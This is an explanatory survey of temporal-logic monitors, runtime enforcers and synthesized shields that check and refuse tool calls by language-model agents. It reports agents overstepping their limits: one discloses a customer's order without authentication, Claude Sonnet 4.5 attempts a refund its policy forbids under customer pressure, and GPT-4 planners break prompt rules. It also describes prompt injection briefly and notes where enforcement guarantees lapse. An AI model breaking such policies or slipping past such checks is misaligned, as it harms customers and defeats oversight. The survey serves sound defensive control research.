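# Temporal-logic monitoring and controller synthesis for language-model agents: what the published systems compute

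## Agents, tool-call traces and temporal rules

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching a mailbox, looking up an order or issuing a refund. Many of the rules an agent should follow concern the order of its actions. For example, reading a customer's order is a privacy breach unless the customer has already proved who they are. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for expressing such rules. Computer scientists have used it to check programs since the late 1970s, and researchers have applied it to agents since about 2023. Some build monitors, which are programs that read the record of an agent's actions and report any rule violations. A few attempt controller synthesis, which means computing from a rule a program that prevents violations regardless of what happens around it.

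### The agent loop and its trace

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, divide the agent's work into five steps. The model reads its context (its instructions, the conversation and earlier results) and generates text. A tool call is a structured request to run an external function. If the text contains one, the surrounding software, called the scaffold, extracts it, runs the function and appends the result to the context. These steps repeat until the model generates text with no tool call, and that text goes to the user as the answer.

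Every outside effect passes through the scaffold, which makes it the natural place to record the trace, the ordered list of tool calls and their results. A prefix is the part of the trace recorded so far. For each step, Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, store the tool's name, arguments, result and position in the list. Kamath and colleagues also store values from the tool's own database, because some rules depend on facts that appear nowhere in the conversation, such as which card was used to pay for an order. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, state that their monitors neither observe nor constrain the model's reasoning.

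Here is an invented trace of a customer returning a camera. The first three tools come from the retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The confirmation tool was added for this example.

| Step | Tool call | Result | Fact that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_user_id_by_email` | user not found | none |
| 2 | `find_user_id_by_email` | a user ID | `auth` |
| 3 | `get_order_details` | the order | `read` |
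| 4 | `return_delivered_order_items`, refund to the original card | accepted | none |
| 5 | `send_confirmation` | message sent | `confirm` |

The labeler fills in the last column by turning calls and results into the true-or-false facts that rules mention. Simple tests are enough here. `auth` holds when a lookup returns a user, `read` when the agent opens an order, and `confirm` when the mail tool reports success. A further fact, `divert`, would hold when a refund goes to anything except the original payment method or a gift card on the account. For vaguer facts, such as "the customer agreed", the labeler is often another language model. The scaffold can identify a call as a `read` before running it, but it can determine whether `auth` holds only after the result comes back.

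### Three rules in LTLf

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for programs in 1977, combines facts like these with operators about time. Standard LTL describes runs that never stop, but a customer-service session ends, so most work on agents uses LTLf, the version for finite traces.

The first rule concerns order: no reading of orders before authentication. In LTLf it is

`¬read W auth`

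where `¬` means "not" and `W` is "weak until". The rule holds if `read` stays false at every step before the first `auth`, and, should `auth` never come, at every step of the trace. The word "weak" refers to that second case. The ordinary "until", written `U`, would also require that authentication happen at some point, and a customer who asked only about opening hours would then put the agent in breach.

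A prohibition needs the operator `G`, "always" (the letter stands for "globally"):

`G ¬divert`

At every step of the trace, the agent makes no diverted refund. The third rule uses `F`, "eventually" or "finally":

`F confirm`

At some step before the trace ends, a confirmation goes out.

A trace of length n has steps 0 to n−1. `G φ` holds at step i if φ holds at every step from i to n−1, and `F φ` holds at i if φ holds at one or more of those steps. `φ U ψ` holds at i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j. `φ W ψ` holds at i if `φ U ψ` or `G φ` holds there. A trace satisfies a rule if the rule holds at step 0. LTLf also has strong and weak "next" operators, which differ only at the last step, where the strong one is false and the weak one is true.

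Temporal operators can be nested. Elkoussy and Perez give the example `G(search → F cite)`, which means that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. Most realistic obligations are conditional in this way. For example, a shop requires a confirmation only if there was something to confirm.

The ordering rule above captures only part of the policy behind it, because it is satisfied once *anyone* has authenticated, even if the agent then opens someone else's order. Kamath and colleagues' version of the same policy also requires that an earlier lookup succeeded, that the order exists, and that its owner is the authenticated user. Kekatos and colleagues get a similar effect with a first-order temporal logic, whose quantifiers ("for every object") can tie an approval to the particular object that the agent deletes. Plain LTLf can express such a rule only if the labeler does the matching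 and outputs the result as a single fact, such as "authenticated as the owner of this order".

### A rule as an automaton

A computer does not need to reread the whole trace after each call. Every LTLf rule has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves to exactly one next state for each combination of facts. The automaton accepts a trace if it finishes in an accepting state, and it accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the rule. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, compile all their agent rules this way. For `¬read W auth`, three states suffice:

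| State | On `auth` | On `read` without `auth` | On anything else | Accepting? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Cleared | Breached | Waiting | yes | open |
| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | yes | satisfied |
| Breached | Breached | Breached | Breached | no | broken |

On the camera trace, the automaton starts in Waiting. The failed lookup at step 1 makes no fact true, so the automaton stays in Waiting. At step 2 the lookup succeeds, `auth` holds, and the automaton moves to Cleared. Neither the `read` at step 3 nor anything after it changes the state. The verdict is open after step 1 and satisfied from step 2 onward.

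Kamath and colleagues report a τ-bench run that violates the rule. A user named Sofia Li asked to return a digital camera and gave an order number. The agent, running under DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a language model to judge outputs, immediately called `get_order_details` and disclosed the order without authenticating the user. On that first call, `read` holds and `auth` does not, so the automaton goes directly from Waiting to Breached. A successful lookup at step 2 would not repair the breach, because no arrow leaves that state.

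The verdict depends on which states the automaton can still reach. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses the four standard verdicts. A rule is permanently satisfied if the prefix satisfies it and every continuation will too, and permanently violated if the prefix violates it and every continuation will too. It is currently satisfied if the prefix satisfies it but some continuation would violate it, and currently violated if the prefix violates it but some continuation would satisfy it. In the table, "satisfied" and "broken" are the two permanent verdicts, and "open" covers the two current ones.

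Once the automaton is built, checking each new call takes one table lookup. Building it is the slow part, since its size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule. Winkler and colleagues therefore test an alternative called progression, which rewrites the rule after each step into whatever remains to be checked. In the camera trace, `¬read W auth` stays unchanged after the failed lookup and becomes "true" after the successful one. On their benchmarks for rules without arithmetic, progression handled 18% more cases than the automaton method, which timed out on large formulas. Where both succeeded, the automaton was about twice as fast. An agent rule of the size shown here is far too small for automaton size to be a problem, though a conjunction of dozens of rules could be large enough.

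### Why obligations wait for the end

`¬read W auth` and `G ¬divert` are safety rules, so every violation shows in some finite prefix, and the verdict stays broken from then on. `F confirm` is an obligation, and no prefix can prove it violated, because the next call might be the confirmation. Its automaton has two states, "not yet" and "done". In the camera trace, the rule is currently violated, and therefore open, after each of the first four steps, and it becomes satisfied at step 5. Without step 5, the verdict would still be open after step 4, and the violation would become final only when the run ended.

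A rule that requires an action is hard to enforce by refusing calls, because there is no offending call to refuse. Elkoussy and Perez leave such rules out of their online checks and score them on the completed trace. Xiao and colleagues keep a pending obligation active through the session and count it as failed if it is still unmet at the end. They prove that the online and end-of-run verdicts agree for safety rules, provided the rule's assumptions about its environment hold. Kamath and colleagues run a check when the model tries to finish, and the session ends with an error status if calls are still outstanding. None of the three end-of-run checks supplies the missing action itself.

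An obligation can become impossible to meet because of other rules, even when each rule could still be satisfied on its own. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a ticket-booking process. One rule says that after paying, the customer must eventually get a ticket. Another says that getting a ticket and cancelling may not both occur. The customer pays, accepts the terms and then cancels. An enforcer that checked each rule separately would allow the cancellation, because each could still be satisfied at that point. A monitor for all the rules together reports a permanent violation at the cancellation, because getting the ticket that the first rule requires would now break the second.

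### Four jobs

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, divides the field into specification, verification and enforcement. This division is reasonable, but we need to distinguish four jobs. It has no separate category for synthesis, so it can group a program that only reads the trace with one computed to withstand every behaviour of its environment.

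Monitoring checks whether the trace of one run satisfies a rule. Kekatos and colleagues do this on recorded attacks with an existing monitor, MonPoly, without running any agent. In one recording, the calls are a search, a read, a confirmation and a deletion. MonPoly reports no violation because the confirmation gives approval before the deletion. In another, MonPoly flags an export that was never approved.

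Runtime enforcement uses a rule, the trace so far and the model's proposed call to decide whether to run, refuse or change that call. Xiao and colleagues' online mode refuses a call only if it would make a violation permanent.

Model checking determines whether every run of a system model satisfies a rule, and if not, it produces a run that breaks the rule. The model specifies all the system's states and the steps between them. *AgentVerify* (2026) proposes model checking for the operational loops of agents, including memory management and tool invocation. A positive result applies to the real agent only as far as the model is accurate.

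Reactive synthesis takes a rule and a division of the facts into those the controller sets and those its environment sets. It produces a controller that satisfies the rule whatever the environment does, or reports that none exists. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) defines the controller as a function from the environment's moves so far to the controller's next move. Algorithms find this function by treating the rule's automaton as a two-player game.

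The confirmation rule, `F confirm`, shows how monitoring differs from synthesis. Suppose the mail tool can fail at every attempt. As long as the session continues without a confirmation, a monitor correctly reports the rule as open, because a later attempt could still succeed. Synthesis finds the rule unrealizable, because no controller can guarantee that a confirmation is ever sent.

### Why the model resists prediction

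An engineer can often work out from a conventional program's code which call comes next, build a model and check it before deployment. An agent's code fixes the loop and the available tools, but the language model's output determines each call. Wang and Wei (2025) write in *ProbGuard* that agents lack deterministic code paths and that their behaviour emerges from stochastic reasoning and feedback from the environment. Winkler and colleagues give broader reasons for monitoring a system instead of model-checking it: its internal specification may be inaccessible or too complex to formalize, or parts of it may be black boxes.

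An agent can still break a rule that is written in its prompt. In another τ-bench case, reported by Kamath and colleagues, a customer who had paid by credit card pressed for a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in 2025, attempted the refund even though its instructions included the policy forbidding it.

Published systems mostly take one of two approaches. Some treat the model as a source of arbitrary proposals and check each call without assuming anything about which call will come. The check therefore applies equally to a careful model and to one that an attacker has hijacked, but it cannot indicate how likely a violation is or whether the agent will complete its task.

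Other systems estimate the model's behaviour from data. Wang and Wei count transitions between simplified states in recorded runs. In their household example, 31 of the 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, which gives that step a probability of 16.85%. *AgentGuard* (2025) builds and updates a probabilistic model while the agent runs. With these estimates, a system can warn before a rule is close to being broken, but the estimates depend on future runs resembling the recorded ones.

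A third option, described in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), is to build up the states of a task by querying the language model for its actions, then pass the resulting chain of states to a model checker. The queries take most of the running time. The method needs a memoryless model, one whose action depends only on the current state, but a tool-using agent's context grows with every tool result.

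## How monitoring differs from solving a game

A monitor and a solver can start from the same automaton. The monitor follows one path through it as the agent's calls and results arrive. The solver examines every state before the agent starts, to find those from which an enforcer could keep the rule whatever happens next. On many rules the two lead to the same refusals, so it is easy to describe a monitor in the vocabulary of synthesis. Their refusals differ when an event that nobody can refuse might break the rule.

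### The two players

One player in the game is the enforcer, which selects which of the agent's calls to allow. The other is the environment, which determines tool results and outside events, such as a manager's decision or a bank's transfer. The solver treats the environment as an opponent, even if it isn't hostile, because a guarantee has to hold for every order in which outside events could arrive.

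Computer scientists and control engineers developed this idea largely separately. In computer science, Pnueli and Rosner posed the problem of computing, from a temporal rule, a program that must respond to inputs it does not choose (*On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, 1989). Older methods extracted a program from a proof that some trace satisfies the rule. Comparing the two fields, Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues point out that such a program is correct only for some behaviours of its environment (*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, 2016). Pnueli and Rosner, like two other groups at the time, instead looked for a winning strategy in a game against the environment. A rule is realizable if such a strategy exists, and many rules that some trace satisfies are not realizable.

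*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) divides the events in systems like factories and communication networks into controllable ones, which a supervisor may disable, and uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet. After each event, the supervisor lists the events that may come next, and the list must always include the uncontrollable ones. Control engineers call the supervised system the plant. For a tool-using agent, the plant consists of the language model, its tools and the people around it.

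### Computing the winning region

The solver needs a graph of states and events. Each state must record enough history to determine which events can happen next and the rule's current status, so in practice the graph combines a model of the plant with the rule's automaton. A state is bad if the rule is already broken there.

Let W₀ be the set of all states that are not bad. Then compute

`Wᵢ₊₁ = { s in Wᵢ : every uncontrollable event possible in s leads to a state in Wᵢ }`

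The computation starts with all the states that are not bad and repeatedly removes any state from which an uncontrollable event leads outside the set. Because the graph is finite, a pass eventually removes nothing. The remaining set W is a fixed point of the operation and is the winning region. Eclipse's *Synthesis guarantees*, a lesson from a course on supervisor synthesis, describes the process as pushing badness backwards through the uncontrollable events.

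In any state in W, the enforcer allows a call if it leads to a state in W and refuses it otherwise. A run that begins in W therefore stays in W, because no uncontrollable event leads out of it and the enforcer refuses every call that would.

The enforcer built from W is maximally permissive, meaning that no correct enforcer can allow more. A call leading out of W would put the run in a bad state or in one that the solver removed. Every removed state has an uncontrollable event leading to a bad state or to a state removed in an earlier pass, so a chain of events that the enforcer cannot stop could take the run from there to a bad state. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) states the same property for each action, saying that a maximally permissive shield disables an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

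Some versions of the game require the agent to act on every turn. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the method, a state is dangerous if the environment has a damaging reply to every action open to the agent. In the review's example, a delivery drone can fly north or east from its cell, and the wind can push it into the same building either way. An enforcer of tool calls can usually also refuse everything and wait, which is why the formula above includes only uncontrollable events.

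### A payment that needs approval

Suppose an agent may schedule a payment. A human may approve it, and the bank may settle it at any time after scheduling. The enforcer can refuse the scheduling call but not the approval or the settlement. The rule is "no settlement before approval", written `¬settle W approve`, where `W` is the "weak until" operator, not the winning region.

| State | Call the enforcer can refuse | Events it cannot refuse | First pass | Second pass |
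|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | schedule → Scheduled, unapproved | approve → Approved, unscheduled | stays | stays |
| Approved, unscheduled | schedule → Scheduled, approved | none | stays | stays |
| Scheduled, unapproved | none | approve → Scheduled, approved; settle → Settled without approval | removed | |
| Scheduled, approved | none | settle → Settled with approval | stays | stays |
| Settled with approval | none | none | stays | stays |
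| Settled without approval | none | none | bad from the outset | |

W₀ contains every state except "Settled without approval". The first pass removes "Scheduled, unapproved", because the bank could settle the payment from there. The second pass removes nothing, because the arrow from Start to the removed state is the scheduling call, which the enforcer can block. The winning region has four states, and the synthesized enforcer blocks the scheduling call until the payment is approved.

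Now suppose the agent schedules the payment immediately and the bank settles it an hour later, with no approval. A monitor of the rule reports "open" after the scheduling and "broken" at the settlement, when the money has gone. A monitor that could refuse calls would not prevent this either, because the scheduling call breaks no rule and the settlement is not a call.

The monitor's verdict of "open" was correct because the human could still have approved before the bank settled. The solver checks a stronger condition, that the enforcer can keep the rule whatever the environment does.

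Ramadge and Wonham express this requirement as a condition on sets of traces. Let L be the set of all traces the plant can produce and K the set we want. They write K̄ for K together with all its prefixes, and Σᵤ for the uncontrollable events. K is controllable if

`K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄`

which means that when an uncontrollable event can follow a prefix of a wanted trace, the result is still a prefix of a wanted trace. In the payment example, K consists of the complete traces "schedule, approve, settle" and "approve, schedule, settle", with their prefixes. It is not controllable, since "schedule" is a prefix in K, settlement can follow it, and "schedule, settle" is not in K. Ramadge and Wonham show that every K has a unique largest controllable subset, though this may be empty. Here it contains "approve, schedule, settle" and its prefixes.

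The guarantee therefore requires the enforcer to rule out some harmless sequences, such as "schedule, approve, settle". If the bank always takes two days and the manager always answers within an hour, refusing early scheduling is pointless, and the remedy is to put those times into the model. If the bank only *usually* takes two days, this remedy is unavailable, because the solver gives unlikely events the same weight as likely ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a probabilistic alternative. It treats an action as safe if choosing the safest actions afterwards would keep the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps below a threshold. But such a shield evaluates each step separately, without counting the risks already taken. In the review's example, the threshold is 0.1 over four steps, and a policy can take one risky action without exceeding it.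 The shield allows the risky action at every step, so the whole run can exceed the threshold.

With six states, the answer is easy to see without an algorithm. Ramadge and Wonham also give a slightly harder puzzle, in which a cat and a mouse move through a five-room maze with one-way doors. The supervisor can close every door except one. It must keep the animals from ever sharing a room, and it must always remain possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The joint model has 25 states, but the computed supervisor needs only two. When one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other in. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor also lets it enter only rooms it can return from.

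### When no enforcer exists

If the payment example had no approval event, perhaps because somebody forgot to connect the approval button, an enforcer could still keep the rule by never scheduling anything. A solver that checks only safety would return that enforcer.

Control engineers exclude this kind of answer by marking the states in which the work counts as finished, here "Settled with approval". A supervisor is nonblocking if every state that the run can reach has a path to a marked state. The solver now removes a state if an uncontrollable event leads out of the set or if no path within the set leads to a marked state. It removes "Scheduled, unapproved" as before. Start then has no path to a marked state, because its only remaining event is the scheduling call. The solver removes Start too and, because the run begins there, reports that no nonblocking enforcer exists. A monitor never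 reports this, because it gives verdicts on traces, and on this system its verdict is "open" until a settlement arrives.

The result depends on which states the modeller marks. If a run in which nobody pays anything is also acceptable, the modeller marks Start too, and the enforcer that refuses everything becomes a valid solution. Eclipse's course leaves the modeller to decide which states to mark and which events are controllable.

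Safety alone can also be impossible to guarantee. If the approval event is restored but a standing order has already scheduled the payment when the agent's run begins, the run starts in "Scheduled, unapproved". That state is outside the winning region, so the solver finds that no safe enforcer exists. The monitor's verdict is again "open", because the approval might still come before the payment.

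Whether a solution exists can depend on which of the two research traditions' requirements is used. Nonblocking requires only that a path to the end stays open, so the original payment example meets it even if the human never approves anything. Reactive synthesis for the obligation "the payment eventually settles with approval" requires the controller to fulfil it whatever the environment does. No controller can do this if the human never answers, so the obligation is unrealizable on the same six states.

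When a specification with several goals is unrealizable, a controller may still be able to guarantee some of them. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a single fixed-point computation to find which combinations of goals a controller can guarantee from each state. This ran up to a hundred times faster than solving a separate game for each combination.

### When blocking at the last moment is enough

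Suppose every step into a bad state is a call that the enforcer can refuse. Then the simplest enforcer, which refuses a call only if that call would itself break the rule, is already maximally permissive for safety.

The proof needs only one pass of the algorithm, which starts from W₀, the set of all states that are not bad. By assumption, no uncontrollable event leads from W₀ to a bad state, so the first pass removes nothing and W = W₀. The enforcer built from W therefore refuses exactly the calls that lead into a bad state. The last-moment blocker refuses the same calls, so solving the game would not change which calls are refused.

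Many rules for agents already have this form. In `¬read W auth`, the forbidden step is the agent's own attempt to read an order, and the scaffold can refuse it. The payment rule does not have this form, but an author can rewrite it as "no scheduling before approval", or `¬schedule W approve`, which does. The only step into a bad state is then the scheduling call, so a monitor that blocks at the last moment refuses the same calls as the synthesized enforcer.

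Whoever wrote the second rule solved the game by hand. They noticed that they could not control settlement, traced it back to the last event they could refuse, and moved the prohibition there. This works well for six states, but it gets harder when several uncontrollable events can follow one another, and the result can go out of date. If the bank later lets merchants trigger a payment by direct debit, `¬schedule W approve` no longer implies `¬settle W approve`, and a monitor of the rewritten rule gives no warning. Adding the new event to the model and running the solver again will reveal the problem.

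The equivalence also covers only safety. A blocker can enforce every rule and still leave the agent with no way to finish. Ramadge and Wonham show that two supervisors that each leave a way to finish may leave none when they run together. For safety rules without a finishing requirement, an engineer can solve for each rule separately, allow only the calls that every resulting supervisor allows, and get the same result as solving for all the rules at once.

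### Shields that mask and shields that replace

Most machine-learning work calls this kind of enforcer a "shield". The term comes from *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), which aimed to protect hardware designs too complex to verify. Its shield reads a circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects the outputs. The circuit and shield together must always obey the rules, and the shield must change an output only when necessary, and as little as possible.

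Bloem and colleagues use the example of a traffic-light controller at a crossing. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. If the controller outputs green for both roads, the shield must immediately output something else. Earlier enforcement methods halted the program, suppressed or inserted actions, or delayed actions until they were known to be safe. Bloem and colleagues reject all of these for hardware because it needs an output at every clock tick. By contrast, a scaffold that receives a tool call can usually refuse it and wait.

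*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies shields to agents that learn by trial and error, either before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield masks unsafe actions by giving the agent a list of safe ones to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe action. For a language-model agent, masking would mean withholding the scheduling tool until approval arrives. Replacement would mean running a different call, and a sensible substitute for "schedule this payment" is not easy to find.

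Both kinds of shield come from the same winning region, and both have to intervene early. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything abnormal is detectable. They also state that the solver can use a coarse model of the world, provided that the model includes everything the real environment can do. For example, if a bank can settle a payment in a way that the model omits, the guarantee fails.

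### Where the language model sits

For safety rules, when the enforcer can refuse every proposal from the language model, the opponent in the game is the tool results, together with the people and institutions behind them. Nobody can predict the model's choices, but they do not enter the fixed-point computation, which removes states only because of uncontrollable events.

Shields for other systems are equally independent of what they guard. Bloem and colleagues' "generic shield" has to work for any hardware design, and Alshiekh and colleagues make a similar, qualified claim for learning algorithms.

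An enforcer that can only refuse actions depends on the model to meet obligations. Ehlers and colleagues compare supervisors to parents, who can forbid things but cannot "make things happen". The enforcer can ensure that settling a payment remains possible, but it cannot make the model settle it. If the enforcer refuses to let the model end the session, the model could still keep searching the mailbox indefinitely.

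The fixed point for obligations shows where the difference enters. It grows where the safety version shrinks. In the form that Weinhuber and colleagues give, it starts from the states where the goal holds and repeatedly adds any state in which the controller has a move that leads into the set, whatever the environment does:

`Win₀ = goal states`

`Winᵢ₊₁ = Winᵢ ∪ { s : some controller move leads to Winᵢ under every environment move }`

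If the goal is "Settled with approval" and the bank always eventually settles an approved payment, the first pass adds "Scheduled, approved" to the set of states from which the controller can guarantee the goal. The second pass adds "Approved, unscheduled" only if the controller can make the scheduling call itself. If it can only allow the call, that state is left out, because the model is then part of the environment and may never propose the call. "Start" is left out in either case because the human may never approve.

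A shield that replaces actions can therefore guarantee some obligations that an enforcer that only refuses actions cannot. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) adds a similar ability to control theory through a class of forcible events. Its algorithm still computes a maximally permissive, nonblocking supervisor, and also records the states in which the supervisor forces an event. For an agent, forcing would mean that the scaffold sends the confirmation email itself when the model fails to send it.

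### What each costs

A synthesized enforcer does constant work per step, just as a monitor with a fixed automaton does. Synthesis requires extra computation only when the enforcer is being built.

Synthesis for rules in LTLf is 2EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm's worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule. Nearly all of that time goes into building the automaton, which many monitors also have to do. Weinhuber and colleagues note that solving the game on a finished automaton takes time linear in the number of states. De Giacomo and colleagues say that automata of doubly exponential size are rare in practice.

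An engineer who draws the automata directly avoids that extra computation. For a plant with m states and a desired behaviour with n states, Ramadge and Wonham's computation finishes after at most mn passes, each polynomial in m and n. But each added component multiplies m by its own number of states. Ten independent tools with four states each give about a million combinations, which is still feasible because *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods handle environments with billions of states. Five more such tools would bring the total to about a billion.

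A monitor needs a rule and a labeler. A solver also needs a model of the environment, so someone has to write down what the bank, the manager and the mail server might do. For most agents, that model is probably harder to obtain than the rule or the labeler.

### Four questions to put to a paper

A paper's terminology is a poor guide to what its system computes, because "enforcement", "shield" and "formal guarantee" can all describe a system that only blocks actions at the last moment. Four questions are more reliable for identifying the computation.

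1. *Does it model events that cannot be refused?* An agent that releases software cannot refuse a production incident, for instance. If the formal model contains only the agent's own calls, the environment has no moves and there is no game to solve. A paper may have good reason for this, but it should be able to say why no tool result or outside event can break its rules.

2. *Does it compute a winning region?* The evidence is an algorithm that works backwards from the bad states, or forwards and backwards over a whole graph, before the run starts. MENTOR, an agent shield computed by solving a game, is one of the few that qualify. Translating a rule into an automaton is only the first step, and monitors take it too.

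3. *Does it block calls that break nothing yet?* In the payment example, this means refusing to schedule before approval when the rule mentions only settlement. It matters which rule the system was given. A monitor of `¬schedule W approve` refuses the same call, but there the foresight belongs to whoever wrote the rule.

4. *Can it report that no enforcer exists?* A solver can return this answer before anyone deploys the agent. A system that accepts every rule and starts checking has no way to tell its users that they have asked for something impossible.

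## Systems that refuse an action after the model proposes it

The most direct way to enforce a rule on an agent is to check each action the model proposes and refuse any that breaks the rule. Six systems published between 2023 and 2026 do this. Others, such as Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C and the robot planner SELP, intervene while the model is still generating its proposal. Checking a finished proposal requires no access to the model's internals, so the same checker works with any model. After a refusal, however, the model may repeat the proposal or have no permitted action left. None of the six systems computes in advance whether its rules leave the agent a way to finish its task, so each needs a remedy for cases where they don't.

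### Prohibitions for household robots

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, released 2023, presented at ICRA 2024) describes the earliest of these systems for robots that take their plans from a language model. A user states each rule in English, for example that the robot must enter the living room before the bathroom. A language model translates the rule into LTL, and an expert checks the formula. The system then joins the formulas with "and" and compiles them into one automaton.

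Before each action, the system predicts which facts the action will change and moves the automaton accordingly. It allows the action if the automaton can still reach an accepting state. If the agent proposes to stop, the automaton must already be in an accepting state. One test rule requires the robot to close the fridge at some point after opening it. The robot may open the fridge and go on to other things, because it can still close the door later, but it may not end the task with the door open.

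Because a single automaton encodes all the rules, the check also detects conflicts between them. In the ticket-booking example, the safety chip would refuse the cancellation after payment because no path to an accepting state would remain.

When the chip refuses an action, a language model writes an explanation of the violation, and the system adds it to the planner's prompt. Yang and colleagues do this because, without this feedback, the planner is likely to pick a similar action again. In their example, a robot in the kitchen has to reach the toilet. The planner proposes walking to the bathroom, and the chip refuses because the robot must visit the living room first. The planner then proposes the living room, and the chip refuses again because the robot must visit the bedroom before that. On the third attempt, the robot heads for the bedroom.

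The main test used GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks, with one to five rules per task. On the more realistic of two rule sets, GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt completed every task but obeyed the rules in only 56% of runs. With the safety chip and expert-checked formulas, it completed 98% of tasks and obeyed the rules in every run. Without the expert's check, it completed 88% of tasks and obeyed the rules in 94% of runs.

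Further experiments used a Spot robot on two tasks with up to ten rules each. The chip again had a 98% completion rate and a 100% safety rate. Putting the rules in the prompt gave a 98% completion rate and a 34% safety rate, and the safety rate was zero with more than five rules. In three other tests, the rules contradicted the task. The planners without the chip attempted the task and broke the rules, while the chip aborted it.

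Yang and colleagues promise "verifiable guarantees that safety constraints will not be violated", on the stated condition that the system knows which facts are true and correctly predicts what each action will change. In the simulated tests the simulator supplied the facts, and in the robot tests they assumed no mechanical failures and no translation errors. Under those conditions, the system's design almost guarantees perfect safety. The 98% completion rate is more informative, because it shows that a planner can usually find another way after a refusal.

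### Rules without temporal operators

A 2024 workshop paper, *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, applies the same approach to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. The system limits what the agent can do after reading the hidden instructions, rather than trying to detect them. Developers write security rules in a dedicated language, and an analyzer checks the agent's current state against them before each action. If a rule forbids the action, the analyzer raises an error.

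In the paper's words, an approved action has a "formal guarantee that none of the rules specified in the policy are violated". The guarantee covers only those rules, so an injected instruction still succeeds if the rules allow the action it requests. According to the abstract, the analyzer prevents security vulnerabilities in real-world agents, but the abstract gives no attack rates or baselines.

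*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules with three main parts: a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's opening example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation.

AgentSpec has no temporal operators. Its grammar allows only true-or-false predicates, their negations and lists of predicates that must all hold. Each predicate is a Python function that can read the whole trajectory, so a programmer could write one that checks for an earlier approval. AgentSpec can run such a function, but without a formula to analyse, it cannot compile the rule into an automaton, distinguish an obligation that is still pending from one that has been violated, or detect conflicts between rules.

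AgentSpec can enforce a rule by stopping the agent, asking the user, running a predefined action, or having the language model reconsider. Predefined actions let it do more than refuse what the model proposes. For example, one driving rule sets new following and stopping distances when another vehicle comes within ten metres.

The authors tested rules they had written by hand in three domains, each time comparing the agent with and without AgentSpec or counting what the rules caught:

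- **Code.** They gave an agent 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories. Their counts add up to 422 attempts to run code, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% matches these counts if one leaves out two categories in which the agent turned out not to have written the risky code. When the authors reviewed the flagged programs, they allowed 58 as harmless.
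- **Household robots.** Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. With them, it carried out none in any of the ten categories. Its completion rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%.
- **Driving.** Six rules prevented the violations in all eight scenarios.

These results show that the language can express rules against known hazards. They are weaker evidence about hazards that nobody has described, because the code rules were developed from the benchmark's own risk descriptions. Later work on game-solving shields uses AgentSpec as a baseline.

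Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. For the household robot, they report that 95.56% of the cases these rules flagged were hazardous (precision) and that the rules flagged 70.96% of the hazardous cases (recall). Elsewhere, the paper gives 95.56% as the share of hazardous cases stopped, which would be the recall. If 70.96% is the correct recall, the rules o1 wrote missed about three in ten hazardous cases.

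Some rules were too loose and others too strict. A rule about lighted candles did not check that the candle was lit, and a rule about dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a plant. In the other domains, o1's rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

The checks take a few milliseconds, and the paper claims "strong safety guarantees" for the system. The strength of those guarantees depends on how the system enforces a rule. Stopping the agent prevents the action. If the system instead asks the model to reconsider, the model proposes a corrected action, and the formal semantics specifies no further check before that action is executed. The informal description says that the system re-evaluates after each action, which could be too late if the corrected action also violates a rule.

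### Rules written by a critic

In the safety chip and AgentSpec, the rules exist before the agent starts. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, add rules between runs. One language model, the actor, chooses actions in a household simulator or in the game Minecraft. A second, the critic, reads completed runs and writes LTL rules of the form

`G(condition → X permitted or forbidden action)`

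where `X` means "at the next step". One such rule forbids crafting a wooden pickaxe when the agent already has one. A second pickaxe would do no harm, so this is a rule about efficiency rather than safety. Others come from the environment's error messages, such as the one the agent gets when it tries to mine a diamond without an iron pickaxe.

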